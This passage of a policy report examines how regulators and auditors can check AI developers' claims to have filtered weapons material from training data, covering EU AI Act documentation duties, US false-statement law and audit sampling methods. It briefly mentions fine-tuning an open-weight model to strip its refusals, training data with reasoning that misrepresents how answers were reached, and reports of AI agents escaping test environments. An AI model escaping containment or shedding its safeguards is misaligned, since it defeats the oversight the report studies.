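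This is useful evidence about the worst that someone could do with the released weights. Outsiders can test it by downloading the same model and trying to do better. But the fact that the model stayed below the "High" level is not evidence that the filter worked, because OpenAI had also placed o3 below that level, and o3 did better on most of the internal tests.

Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The browser lets the model look up facts that a filter may have removed from training, so the final scores mix what the model learned with what it found online. Wallace and colleagues also trained the model on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, so WMDP could no longer serve as an independent test of that version.

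For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused the CBRN filter from GPT-4o and also cut several biology-related datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o4-mini whose refusals they had removed. OpenAI had not cut o4-mini's biology data in this way. The two models had similar general ability, and gpt-oss did about as well in biology as that ability would predict. The researchers concluded that halving the data had no substantial effect.

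If anything, that result is evidence against a strong effect. But it is a weak test of the CBRN filter, because the described difference between the two models' data is a halving of the biology text. That is much milder than removing a subject, and a model can still learn a fact from the copies that remain. The models also differ in other ways, so o4-mini is not an unfiltered version of the same model.

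Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may not get quick gains from training gpt-oss on more biology text. They base this on the comparison with o4-mini, so it applies to general biology and not necessarily to the weapons material that the filter removed. They acknowledge that additional pretraining on the filtered documents might have raised the model's abilities further. That experiment would test the filter much more directly, but OpenAI would have to run it or give someone else the documents.

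## What regulators can require developers to show

Testers outside a company can only infer what a filter did from how the finished model behaves. In the European Union, the AI Office can ask the developer directly, and the European Commission can fine a developer that gives a misleading answer. Providers of general-purpose models must also keep a technical file on each model that describes how they filtered the training data. But a provider can truthfully describe its filtering in a sentence or two, so what officials learn about a weapons filter depends mostly on their follow-up questions.

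### The technical file

Annex XI of the AI Act, as worded in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires the file to cover "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)", how the provider obtained and selected its data, and measures to detect unsuitable sources. The provider must therefore describe its filtering in the file, but it can leave a weapons filter out of its public summary. The file stays with the provider until the AI Office asks for it.

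*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) includes a Model Documentation Form for compiling this information. Signatories may use the form or record the same information in another way. Some of the form's fields are relevant to claims about filtering.

| Field | What the provider enters | Suggested length | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data curation methodologies | A general description of how it processed the data, including cleaning | 300 words | AI Office, national authorities, companies building on the model |
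| Measures to detect unsuitability of data sources | Any methods for spotting unsuitable sources | 400 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| How data was obtained and selected | Its methods for collecting, choosing and labelling data, and for generating synthetic data | 300 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Number of data points | The size of the training data | A figure | AI Office (two significant figures), national authorities (one) |
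| Design specifications of the training process | The main training stages and design choices | 400 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Model authenticity | Evidence of the model's origin, such as a secure hash (a digital fingerprint of the file), where available | None given | AI Office, national authorities |

None of these fields mentions weapons. The example of cleaning is the removal of irrelevant content such as advertisements, and the examples of unsuitable material are illegal content, sexual abuse imagery, intimate images shared without consent, and unlawfully processed personal data. Providers also judge unsuitability by the model's intended uses, so a paper on how viruses spread may be suitable for a model meant to help scientists. A provider can still report a CBRN filter in either of the first two fields, because their examples are not exhaustive.

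A short entry would be enough, such as this invented one: "We removed duplicates, advertising and low-quality pages, and used automated classifiers to filter out material on weapons of mass destruction." An official would learn the topic and the general method from it, but not the threshold, the amount removed, the recall, or whether the filter also ran on the late-pretraining mix and the fine-tuning data.

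The size field is more precise than the three bands in the public summary, but regulators still can't tell from it how much a filter removed. A provider that trained on 15 trillion tokens enters 1.5 × 10^13, which covers anything from 14.5 to 15.5 trillion. A filter that removed 0.5% of the corpus would remove about 75 billion tokens, well within that rounding. Like the public summary, the field leaves out the size of the corpus before filtering.

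A secure hash lets an official confirm that the file describes the weights the company released, but not that the company trained those weights on the data in the file. If the company offers the model only as a service, it can give the service's web address instead of a hash.

Companies that build products on a model should receive the curation entry without asking, although they must respect the provider's trade secrets. They are the only private parties who see any part of the file, and they could compare the entry with the system card. Signatories must also keep earlier versions for ten years after the model's release, so an official can check whether the description of a filter changed after someone questioned it.

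### What goes into a Model Report

Providers of the most capable models have further duties under Article 55, because the AI Act treats those models as posing "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out how signatories can meet these duties. Signatories must always assess four risks, including the risk that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. They then explain to the AI Office, in a confidential Model Report, why they consider the risks acceptable.

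Measure 5.1 requires "appropriate" safety mitigations that are robust enough against jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning, given how the provider releases the model. Filtering and cleaning training data is the first of its eight examples. Samwald and colleagues illustrate it with data that could give a model undesirable tendencies, such as written reasoning that misrepresents how an answer came about. Although that illustration concerns a model's behavior rather than its knowledge of weapons, a CBRN filter also counts as filtering training data. The chapter's introduction encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly harming useful biomedical abilities. But signatories can choose other mitigations instead of filtering.

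In the Model Report, the signatory describes its training method and data at a "high level" and explains how they differ from those of its other models (Measure 7.1). This comparison could be the most useful part for checking a filtering claim, because developers often reuse the same sentence about data in successive system cards. A signatory that filtered weapons material from one model but not from its successor should mention the change in the comparison.

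Measure 7.3 requires the signatory to describe all the safety mitigations it implemented, how they satisfy Measure 5.1, and what their limitations are. A company that advertises a CBRN filter in its system card should therefore also describe it in the report, and the AI Office can compare the two accounts. A signatory that described the limitations frankly would say that the filter missed some documents and that a search tool can supply facts the model never learned, but it does not have to quantify either limitation.

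Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to test a mitigation's effectiveness in proportion to how much they rely on it when deciding that the risk is acceptable. A company that relies mainly on refusals and on screening users' requests can mention its data filter briefly and test it lightly. But a company that releases open weights and argues that the model never learned the dangerous material should test that argument against fine-tuning attacks, among other things.

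The report must also compare the model's risk when its mitigations are in place with its risk when testers have drawn out its full abilities. This comparison works well for refusals, which testers can remove. Testers can assess a filter this way only if they have a matching model trained on unfiltered data, and the Code does not require signatories to train one.

Signatories report the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each, and the AI Office can ask for more. Even a few samples can show whether a low score on a weapons test came from refusals or from wrong answers.

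### When the report arrives and what it leaves out

Under Measure 7.7, signatories must give the AI Office the Model Report by the day the model goes on the market. They may redact only what national security laws require them to. Such redactions are likely in the description of a filter for nuclear material if a government gave the company classified advice on what to remove.

The AI Office does not approve the report before release. If it believes a signatory is acting in good faith, it can accept a short interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The interim report must include the reasons for proceeding, but it can leave out the description of training data and the list of mitigations. Officials might therefore first read about a filter three weeks after release, when anyone could already have downloaded an open-weight model.

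On request, a signatory must supply a "detailed description" of its mitigations (Measure 10.1) and evidence of the key decisions behind them. The measures do not require it to submit the corpus, the removed documents, the filter's code, keyword list or threshold, or a measured recall. The description might include a recall figure, but a company that never measured recall could still describe its filter at length.

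Samwald and colleagues come closest to giving outsiders access to the data in an appendix on evaluators. It requires signatories to give evaluation teams, including independent external ones, "relevant training data" as appropriate for the risk and the test. An evaluator hired to assess CBRN risk could cite this to ask for a sample of the filtered corpus. The company could reply that its evaluators only need to query the model, which is true for most published tests.

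### How the AI Office could test the claim

*Article 91* of the AI Act lets the European Commission request the documentation that a provider has drawn up "or any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. If the provider's lawyers respond on its behalf, the provider is still responsible for any incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

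The second half of that power matters most for checking filtering claims. The table traces each part of a claim through the file and lists what an official could ask for next.

| Part of the claim | What the file already contains | A useful follow-up request |
|---|---|---|
| Process | A general description of curation, and a list of mitigations | The filter's code, keyword list and threshold, with logs of documents in and out for each corpus |
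| Residue | Possibly a remark on limitations | The labelled test set, its origin, the measured recall, and a sample of the retained documents |
| Training | A description of the training stages, and perhaps a hash of the weights | A list of every dataset at every stage, marked as filtered or unfiltered, with the training logs |
| Effect | Results of CBRN evaluations | Scores for the base model, for successive checkpoints, and for any model trained without the filter |

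Officials can request only information that is necessary for assessing compliance. Necessity is easy to argue if the Model Report cites the filter as a reason why CBRN risk is acceptable. It is harder to argue if the company mentions the filter only in its system card and relies on other safeguards. Even then, Annex XI requires the company to describe its curation accurately, so officials could ask for the logs to check the description. A request for the whole corpus would be much easier to challenge as excessive than a request for a few thousand documents.

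The Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 if the replies are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the kinds of access the Commission may demand, including API access, source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state. Providers must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make them stop logging its activity, which would prevent them from learning which weapons questions the testers asked.

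With the weights, officials could run the fine-tuning tests that an ordinary API user can't. If they also obtained the base model, they could compare its scores with the released model's. Both would be strong tests of the effect claim.

Training data is not on the list. The regulation does allow access up to the level that the provider's own employees have, and some employees can open the corpus. But Article 92 concerns access to the model, and a provider could argue that the model does not include the dataset. Officials who want to measure what a filter missed would probably do better to request a sample under Article 91.

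The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It must consider whether they have had a contract with any provider in the previous 12 months, though a contract does not automatically disqualify them. This requirement may be awkward in biosecurity, where the organisations that can run such tests often work with the developers. SecureBio, for example, worked with OpenAI to test gpt-oss.

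### Penalties

The Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Article 101 allows fines for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, ignoring or misleading an information request, refusing access for an evaluation, and disobeying a corrective order. A false statement in a system card is not itself grounds for a fine. The company becomes liable if it repeats the falsehood in a reply to the Commission, or if it failed to document its data or manage its risks as the Act requires. The Commission could therefore sensibly use an Article 91 information request to quote the public statement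 and ask the company to confirm what it means.

The provider gets at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings before the Commission imposes a fine. The Commission has five years from the conduct to act, and each information request restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, or longer if the provider goes to court. Signatories must keep their documentation for ten years after release, so the records should usually still exist when officials need them.

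Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects regulators to issue more corrective orders than major fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system until its compliance is proven could hurt a company more than a fine. Neither fines nor orders would affect copies of a badly filtered open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

### The first information requests

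The AI Office sent its first formal requests within a month of gaining its enforcement powers. The legal news site Mondaq dates them to 29 August 2026, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported them on 26 August. They fell into two categories:

- Safety and security. The AI Office asked about safety and security measures, independent external evaluations, and how providers monitor their models after release.
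- Transparency and copyright. The AI Office asked providers that had not published detailed training summaries, and had not taken part in informal compliance talks, to supply them and to explain how they respect copyright.

Accounts differ on how many companies received each kind. Mondaq reports more than 30 in the transparency group alone, while Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports more than 30 in total across both subjects. The Commission did not name the recipients at the time.

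None of these accounts mentions the filtering of training data. The Commission has described its questions only by subject, so it may have asked about filters under the heading of safety. But the questions it has made public concern later stages of a model's development and use. In Lisbon in November, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that it had asked the largest companies what measures they had in place, how they used outside experts for testing, and how they monitored released models. A training summary, the subject of the other category, can be complete without mentioning weapons.

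The companies answered, and the AI Office was still analysing their replies in early November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments, including how many had occurred, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. Virkkunen acknowledged that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, even though companies must report serious incidents. Officials would find it much harder to discover a shortfall in a data filter than a break-in at another company, because nobody outside the developer would notice the shortfall.

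Officials also seem to have more urgent concerns than CBRN filters. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen said that the current risks were mainly in cybersecurity and described biological weapons as a more serious future danger.

### Models without a full file

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission says in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. The published list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In the summer of 2025, Meta announced it would not sign, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

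A company that has not signed the Code must still keep the Annex XI file and, if its model poses systemic risk, assess and reduce that risk. But it has not committed to delivering a Model Report in a set format by the day of release. The AI Office can request equivalent information, but it has to know what to ask for and then wait for the answer. Even for a company that has signed, the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

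The exemption for open-source models may matter more for filtering claims. Providers of models under a free and open-source licence don't have to keep the Annex XI file if they meet certain conditions and the model poses no systemic risk. This removes the duty to document filtering for some of the open-weight models where that duty matters most. An open developer can make up for this by publishing more, as *Deep Ignorance* did with its filter, but the Act does not require it.

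Signatories can also do less for a model that they consider "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. For example, they don't need external evaluators. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and its safety mitigations must not differ in a way that could materially raise the risk, as dropping a CBRN filter could. However, the provider makes that judgement itself. Small and medium-sized companies may also give less detail in their reports.

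### Whether the AI Office can do the work

Checking even one filter properly would take biologists or chemists to label documents, people who understand data pipelines, and secure storage for hazardous text. The AI Office has some outside help, including a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider. If some of its members know how to measure a classifier's recall, the panel would be well placed to suggest questions about filters.

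In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that EU regulators still depended on companies to volunteer access to leading models. OpenAI had offered access to one of its models, while the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about another without getting access. The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested the Anthropic model. Since August, the Commission has been able to demand access, and it is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

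The AI Office may keep relying on informal talks even as its powers change. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* explains that the office relied mainly on technical discussions with companies in the first year and expects to continue them, using formal powers where talks are not enough. Informal talks suit data filtering because engineers can explain technical details that a 300-word entry leaves out. But the fines for misleading answers apply to formal requests, so a company's informal account of its filter is weaker evidence than a written reply under Article 91.

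### Why the public does not see the result

Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and it covers both the technical file and the Model Report. The implementing regulation similarly protects documents that the Commission obtains in proceedings that could lead to a fine. The Commission's outside experts must also keep what they see confidential. These rules cover even harmless details, such as a filter's recall, if the company treats them as secret.

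Signatories must publish a summary of the Model Report where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary must describe their safety mitigations at a high level, but they may remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. For a data filter, a sentence like those in current system cards would probably be enough. Oliver and Bommasani encourage signatories to consider publishing parts of the technical documentation, but leave the choice to them.

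The AI Office does not certify filters it finds adequate, so outsiders cannot tell them apart from filters it never asked about. Problems settled in private talks may also leave no public trace. EU supervision therefore adds little credibility to a developer's filtering claim, though it does make an outright lie riskier, because the developer may later have to repeat the claim in a formal reply.

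A developer can reduce this uncertainty without revealing its filter. It could publish the passage of its Model Report that describes the filter, or state publicly that it has given the AI Office the measured recall and the logs. If that statement were false, officials could easily contradict it, though their confidentiality duties might keep them from doing so in public.

### American penalties for false statements

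No U.S. federal law requires developers to keep a file like the one in Annex XI. Two laws do punish some false public statements about safety, which the AI Act does only indirectly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It prohibits developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

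A company that wrote "we removed weapons material from pretraining, so this model cannot help build a weapon" would be making a statement about how it manages such a risk. If it had never run the filter, the statement would be materially false. A vague phrase such as "to ensure data quality and safety" is much harder to prove false. SB 53 also exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. That would protect a company that ran its filter and had a reasonable basis for believing it caught more than it did.

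Under California's law, only the Attorney General can seek penalties, and only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than the possible EU fine. The law also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and staff who worked on the data are among the few people likely to know if a filter never ran.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Under its long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. Companies also need a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. A developer would therefore need evidence that its filter catches 95% of the targeted material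 before advertising that figure, even if the figure later proved correct.

An FTC case would be weakest on materiality, because someone choosing a chatbot for office work may not care what the developer removed from its biology data. A university or hospital that chose an open-weight model because its developer claimed to have filtered out weapons knowledge would have a much stronger complaint. The FTC can compel companies to hand over internal documents, so it could obtain the same filter logs that the AI Office could request. It usually cannot impose a civil penalty for a first deception under Section 5, but it can order the company to stop, then seek penalties if the company breaks the order.

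## Auditing training data under confidentiality

An auditor under contract can check a filter directly by examining its code, the corpus and the training records. The EU's AI Office can request some of the same material, but an auditor needs only the developer's consent and can work with the data for weeks. Such an audit can test the process, residue and training claims. Checking the effect claim still requires testing the model, and an auditor inside the company can run those tests on the base model.

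### Fixing the scope

The auditor and the developer first write down a falsifiable version of the claim that specifies the hazardous topics, the released models and every corpus used at every training stage.

An audit with a narrow scope can reach a true conclusion that misleads readers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a system of outside audits for the leading AI companies, warns of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor checks one part properly and readers take the result as a verdict on the whole. For example, an auditor might find that the flagship model's web corpus is clean without learning that a smaller model was trained on an older, unfiltered one. The audit could just as easily leave out the data mix used late in pretraining.

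The auditor then needs four sets of material from the developer:

- the filter's code, keyword list, classifier and threshold, in the version that ran;
- logs of the filter's decision on each document;
- the corpus before filtering, the retained documents and the removed ones;
- the records that list which files the training run read.

The unfiltered corpus is the item most likely to be missing, because a developer has little commercial reason to store text it decided not to use. Without it, the auditor can search the filtered data but cannot repeat the filtering.

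### Rerunning the filter

To test the process claim, the auditor runs the filter on a random sample of documents from the unfiltered corpus and compares each result with the log and the retained corpus. The sample does not have to contain weapons material, because the filter also makes decisions about harmless documents.

Rerunning the filter on a random sample of documents and comparing the results with the developer's decisions is a good way to catch data that skipped filtering. Suppose a developer with 10 billion documents left a collection of 50 million scientific papers unfiltered, and the filter would have removed a tenth of them. A random sample of 100,000 documents would contain about 50 papers that should have been removed but were not. If instead all 100,000 decisions match, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 differ across the whole corpus. That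 still allows up to 300,000 mismatches, so a developer could have exempted a small collection without the auditor noticing. Drawing a separate sample from each source makes such an exemption harder to hide.

### Measuring recall on hidden documents

To measure recall, the auditor needs hazardous documents that the developer did not use to build the filter. Experts collect them in secret, and the auditor runs them through the whole pipeline, including the steps that extract text from web pages and PDFs.

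The mix of test documents matters as much as their number. In the earlier example, the filter catches 285 of 300 test documents, a recall of 95%. The 300 might include 50 documents of each of six types, and all 15 misses might be scanned PDFs, which would put recall for that type at 70%. If scanned PDFs make up half of the hazardous documents in the real corpus, the true recall is 85%, and the filter misses 15,000 of 100,000 hazardous documents instead of 5,000. The auditor should therefore calculate recall for each type and weight the results by how common each type is among the hazardous documents in the corpus.

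An auditor with access to the unfiltered corpus can estimate the filter's recall without relying on chosen examples. The auditor searches the corpus with separate tools, has experts confirm which documents are hazardous, and counts how many of those the filter removed. If the experts confirm 2,000 and the filter removed 1,900 of them, the estimated recall is 95%. This estimate is too high if the search and the filter miss the same kinds of documents. If both miss every hazardous document in coded slang or less common languages, and these make up a fifth of the total, the filter's true recall is 95% of the other four-fifths, or 76%.

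### What a random sample can find

The simplest test of the residue claim is to draw retained documents at random and have experts read them. In the earlier example, a filter with 95% recall leaves 5,000 hazardous documents in a corpus of about 10 billion, so the probability p that a single draw finds one is one in two million. The probability that n draws all miss is (1 − p)^n, or approximately e^(−np). With a sample of 1 million, np is 0.5, and the auditor has about a 61% chance of finding nothing. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, np has to be about 3, which takes a sample of about 6 million.

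| Filter's recall | Hazardous documents left | Chance that 1 million random documents include none | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (never ran) | 100,000 | 0.005% | 300,000 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 0.7% | 600,000 |
| 95% | 5,000 | 61% | 6 million |
| 99% | 1,000 | 90% | 30 million |

A random sample can reveal that a filter never ran or that it missed half the documents it was meant to remove. It is much less useful for distinguishing a good filter from a very good one. If the auditor finds no hazardous documents in a sample of a million, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 30,000 remain.

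Reading 6 million documents at one minute each would take experts 100,000 hours, or more than 50 working years. A classifier can do the first pass. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless documents, experts have about 6,000 left to read, which takes about 100 hours. But if the classifier misses a fifth of hazardous documents, the required sample rises to 7.5 million. A classifier that resembles the developer's filter may also miss the same documents the filter missed.

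Auditors can also use a classifier to choose where to sample. Suppose an independent classifier ranks all the retained documents, and the top 0.1% (10 million documents) contains 4,000 of the 5,000 hazardous ones. One document in 2,500 in this slice is hazardous, so about 7,500 random draws from it give a 95% chance of finding one. A sample of 50,000 would contain about 20, which would let the auditor estimate that the slice holds roughly 2,400 to 6,200. The other 1,000 are spread over the almost 10 billion documents that the classifier ranked lower, where a 95% chance of finding one would take a random sample of about 30 million.

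To calculate the filter's recall, the auditor needs to know how many hazardous documents it removed as well as how many it left. In the example, the filter discarded about 100 million documents, of which 95,000 were hazardous. A random sample of 100,000 discarded documents would include about 95 hazardous ones, so the auditor could estimate that the filter removed between roughly 77,000 and 116,000 hazardous documents.

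### Searching for known documents and near-copies

The auditor can also search the retained corpus for a list of specific documents that should not be in it, such as a particular weapons manual. A computer can search all 10 billion documents this way, so it can find even a single surviving copy. One hit disproves a claim that the developer removed that document, and a cluster of hits from one website can reveal a source that the filter never covered.

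Searching for exact copies is not enough, because web pages differ in their headers, spelling and formatting. A standard method, MinHash, finds near-copies:

1. A program breaks each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words. The similarity of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in both.
2. It gives every run a pseudo-random number and keeps the smallest number in each document. Two documents have the same smallest number with a probability equal to their similarity.
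3. It repeats this with 100 different numberings, sorts the results into 20 groups of five, and marks two documents as possible copies if all five numbers match in any group.

With these settings, the program marks more than 99.9% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8, about 47% of pairs at 0.5 and about 5% of pairs at 0.3.

Comparing whole texts by the five-word runs they share misses a dangerous passage inside a long document. If someone pastes a 300-word passage into a 10,000-word page, the two are only about 3% similar, although the page contains the whole passage. The auditor should therefore also measure how much of each listed passage appears in a document. Translations, paraphrases and summaries share few five-word runs with the original, so finding them requires software that compares meaning, which takes more computing and produces more false alarms.

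A search of this kind misses hazardous documents that are unlike anything on the list. Random sampling can find them but rarely does, so the auditor needs both methods, and the two together will probably still miss some.

### Tracing the data into the training run

So far the auditor has examined a corpus, but the training claim is about a model. To connect the two, the auditor uses a secure hash of each file to compare the list of files that the training run read with the files in the filtered corpus.

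The number of tokens in the filtered corpus should also match the number processed in training. If the corpus holds 15 trillion tokens, and the logs show 1.6 million training steps with 10 million tokens each, the model processed 16 trillion. The developer then has to explain the extra trillion, which could be repeated text or an undeclared dataset. However, this check catches only large additions. The fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used about 300 million tokens of biology text, which would take up only 30 of the 1.6 million steps.

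The auditor has to repeat the comparison for the fine-tuning data and any text written by older models, then confirm that the final weights match the released ones. These checks all rely on records the developer made. The developer could edit them, or show the auditor a cleaner corpus than the one it used, unless it had committed to the dataset cryptographically beforehand.

### Where the auditor works

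Developers worry that auditors will leak training data, and auditors worry that developers will watch their searches. Three kinds of access balance these concerns differently.

| Arrangement | What the auditor can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Read documents, run searches and question staff at the developer's premises | The developer owns the computer and may see the hidden test documents |
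| Secure computing environment | Run its own tools on the corpus in an isolated system | Setting it up for a corpus of many trillions of tokens is costly |
| Queries whose outputs alone leave | Send code to the data and receive approved results, such as counts | The auditor cannot read a flagged document to judge whether it is hazardous |

Brundage and colleagues point to mergers, in which companies already protect secrets by having a "clean team" examine confidential files in an isolated "clean room". The team stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues also want secure environments to protect the auditor, by preventing the company from observing or influencing the tests. In a filter audit, this protection matters most for the hidden test documents. A developer that sees them can add them to its blocklist, and the next audit would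 overstate the filter's recall.

Query-only access is the least developed option. The non-profit OpenMined makes PySyft, software for analyzing data that the analyst cannot see. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested PySyft with secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that shield data and code from the rest of the machine. According to Brundage and colleagues, the tests had covered only small systems not in commercial use.

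A developer also has a legal reason to restrict queries, because an interface that counts the documents containing a given passage could also reveal whether the corpus includes a novelist's books. The developer will therefore probably want to approve each query. One compromise is to run the counts and near-copy searches over the whole corpus through the interface and have experts read a few thousand flagged documents on site.

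### Inspections in copyright lawsuits

Copyright lawsuits have already forced developers to let opposing parties search their training data. In September 2024, OpenAI and a group of authors suing it, including Paul Tremblay and Sarah Silverman, filed inspection terms with a federal court in California. The authors' lawyers and experts could examine the data at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet connection. They had to sign a confidentiality agreement and leave phones and cameras outside. They could take notes but not copy training data into them.

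In a separate case in New York, OpenAI gave lawyers for *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* two virtual machines (computers simulated on a larger one) to search its data. The lawyers told the court that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching in November 2024 when OpenAI engineers erased the programs and search results on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not its folder structure and file names, so the lawyers could no longer use it to tell where the newspapers' articles had been used. The lawyers said they had to redo a week's work and had no reason to think the deletion was intentional. OpenAI disputed their account, saying that the newspapers had asked for the settings change that caused the problem and that there was no reason to think any files were lost.

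Training data can be deleted before anyone inspects it. In litigation brought by authors, OpenAI's lawyers acknowledged that the company had deleted two book datasets in mid-2022 because it no longer used them. It had trained earlier models on both. An audit contract should therefore require the developer, from the day it makes a filtering claim, to keep the unfiltered corpus and the logs, and should let the auditor keep a protected copy of its own work.

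Auditors can learn as much from staff messages as from the data. In a lawsuit by authors against Meta, internal messages made public in early 2025 showed employees discussing downloads of pirated books from the online library LibGen. A message telling staff to skip a filter because it was delaying a training run would be more useful to an auditor than a large random sample of documents.

The lawsuits are an imperfect model for auditing weapons filters. Newspapers know which articles to look for, so they can rely on a targeted search. A court can also order a reluctant company to cooperate and punish it for destroying evidence, while an auditor under contract can usually only withdraw or report that the company refused.

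### The ICO's review of ten developers

Regulators can also supervise training data by questioning developers, as the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) did. In 2025 the ICO, which enforces data protection law, set up a programme to examine developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built. It chose 11 companies based on how likely they were to break the rules, their UK market share and their use of riskier datasets. It paused its work with xAI after opening a formal investigation into Grok, and in October 2026 it reported on the other ten: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI.

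The ICO chose its areas of focus partly based on information the developers supplied, according to the law firm TLT's summary, *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026). The published accounts do not describe ICO staff searching a training corpus. An earlier ICO plan is consistent with this, since it scheduled formal audits only for police forces, according to Mondaq's *UK Information Commissioners Office Launches AI and Biometrics Strategy*.

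Although the ICO only asked developers questions, it still found weaknesses. It criticised vague statements, such as that training data "may incidentally include personal data", and privacy information scattered over several documents. Readers of system cards face the same two problems. According to the National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*, the ICO also found little evidence that developers' safeguards worked, and many developers did not sufficiently understand whether their datasets contained personal data. An auditor can't establish what a dataset contains by questioning a developer who doesn't know.

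All ten companies made or promised changes, mostly to their privacy notices, legal assessments and procedures for handling people's requests. The ICO is monitoring the promises. Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* was more sceptical and raised the question of what happens when a very large company ignores the law.

The ICO presumes that developers are probably processing especially sensitive personal data, such as health information, unless they can demonstrate that their datasets contain none. It recommends filtering out such data, or not collecting it, where the law provides no basis for using it. Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI* adds that the ICO accepts that this data is hard to identify but does not relax developers' duties for that reason. Someone judging a CBRN filter could likewise presume that a web-scale corpus contains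 hazardous documents until the developer shows otherwise.

### How much assurance an audit gives

Two audits of the same filter can differ greatly in what the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. They designed the levels for audits of whole companies, but access to training data also varies by level. The costs are their rough estimates. The readiness dates are projections they made in January 2026, which assume heavy investment for the two highest levels.

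| Level | Length | Access that matters for a filter | Cost | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The company's statements about its training process | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Subsets of the training data, samples of the logs, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The training data, detailed logs, authority to examine any system | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
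| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, with tamper-evident records, several audit teams and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor would mostly rely on the developer's account of the filter, as a reader of the system card does, but could ask questions. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which the auditor could rerun the filter and measure its recall. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

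An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the subsets are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. This is risky when checking a filter, because a random 1% of the corpus in the example would contain about 50 of the 5,000 remaining hazardous documents, but a 1% chosen by the developer might contain none. The auditor should therefore draw the subset, or at least supply the random numbers that determine it. Tracing all the data into the training run requires the fuller records of AAL-3. Even then, Brundage and colleagues expect that very sceptical parties would not rely on the result where the stakes are very high.

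*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents leading AI developers, covers practices among the Forum's members and explicitly excludes broader AI auditing. It divides outside assessments by purpose: confirming the developer's own evaluations, testing the same claim with different methods, and supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

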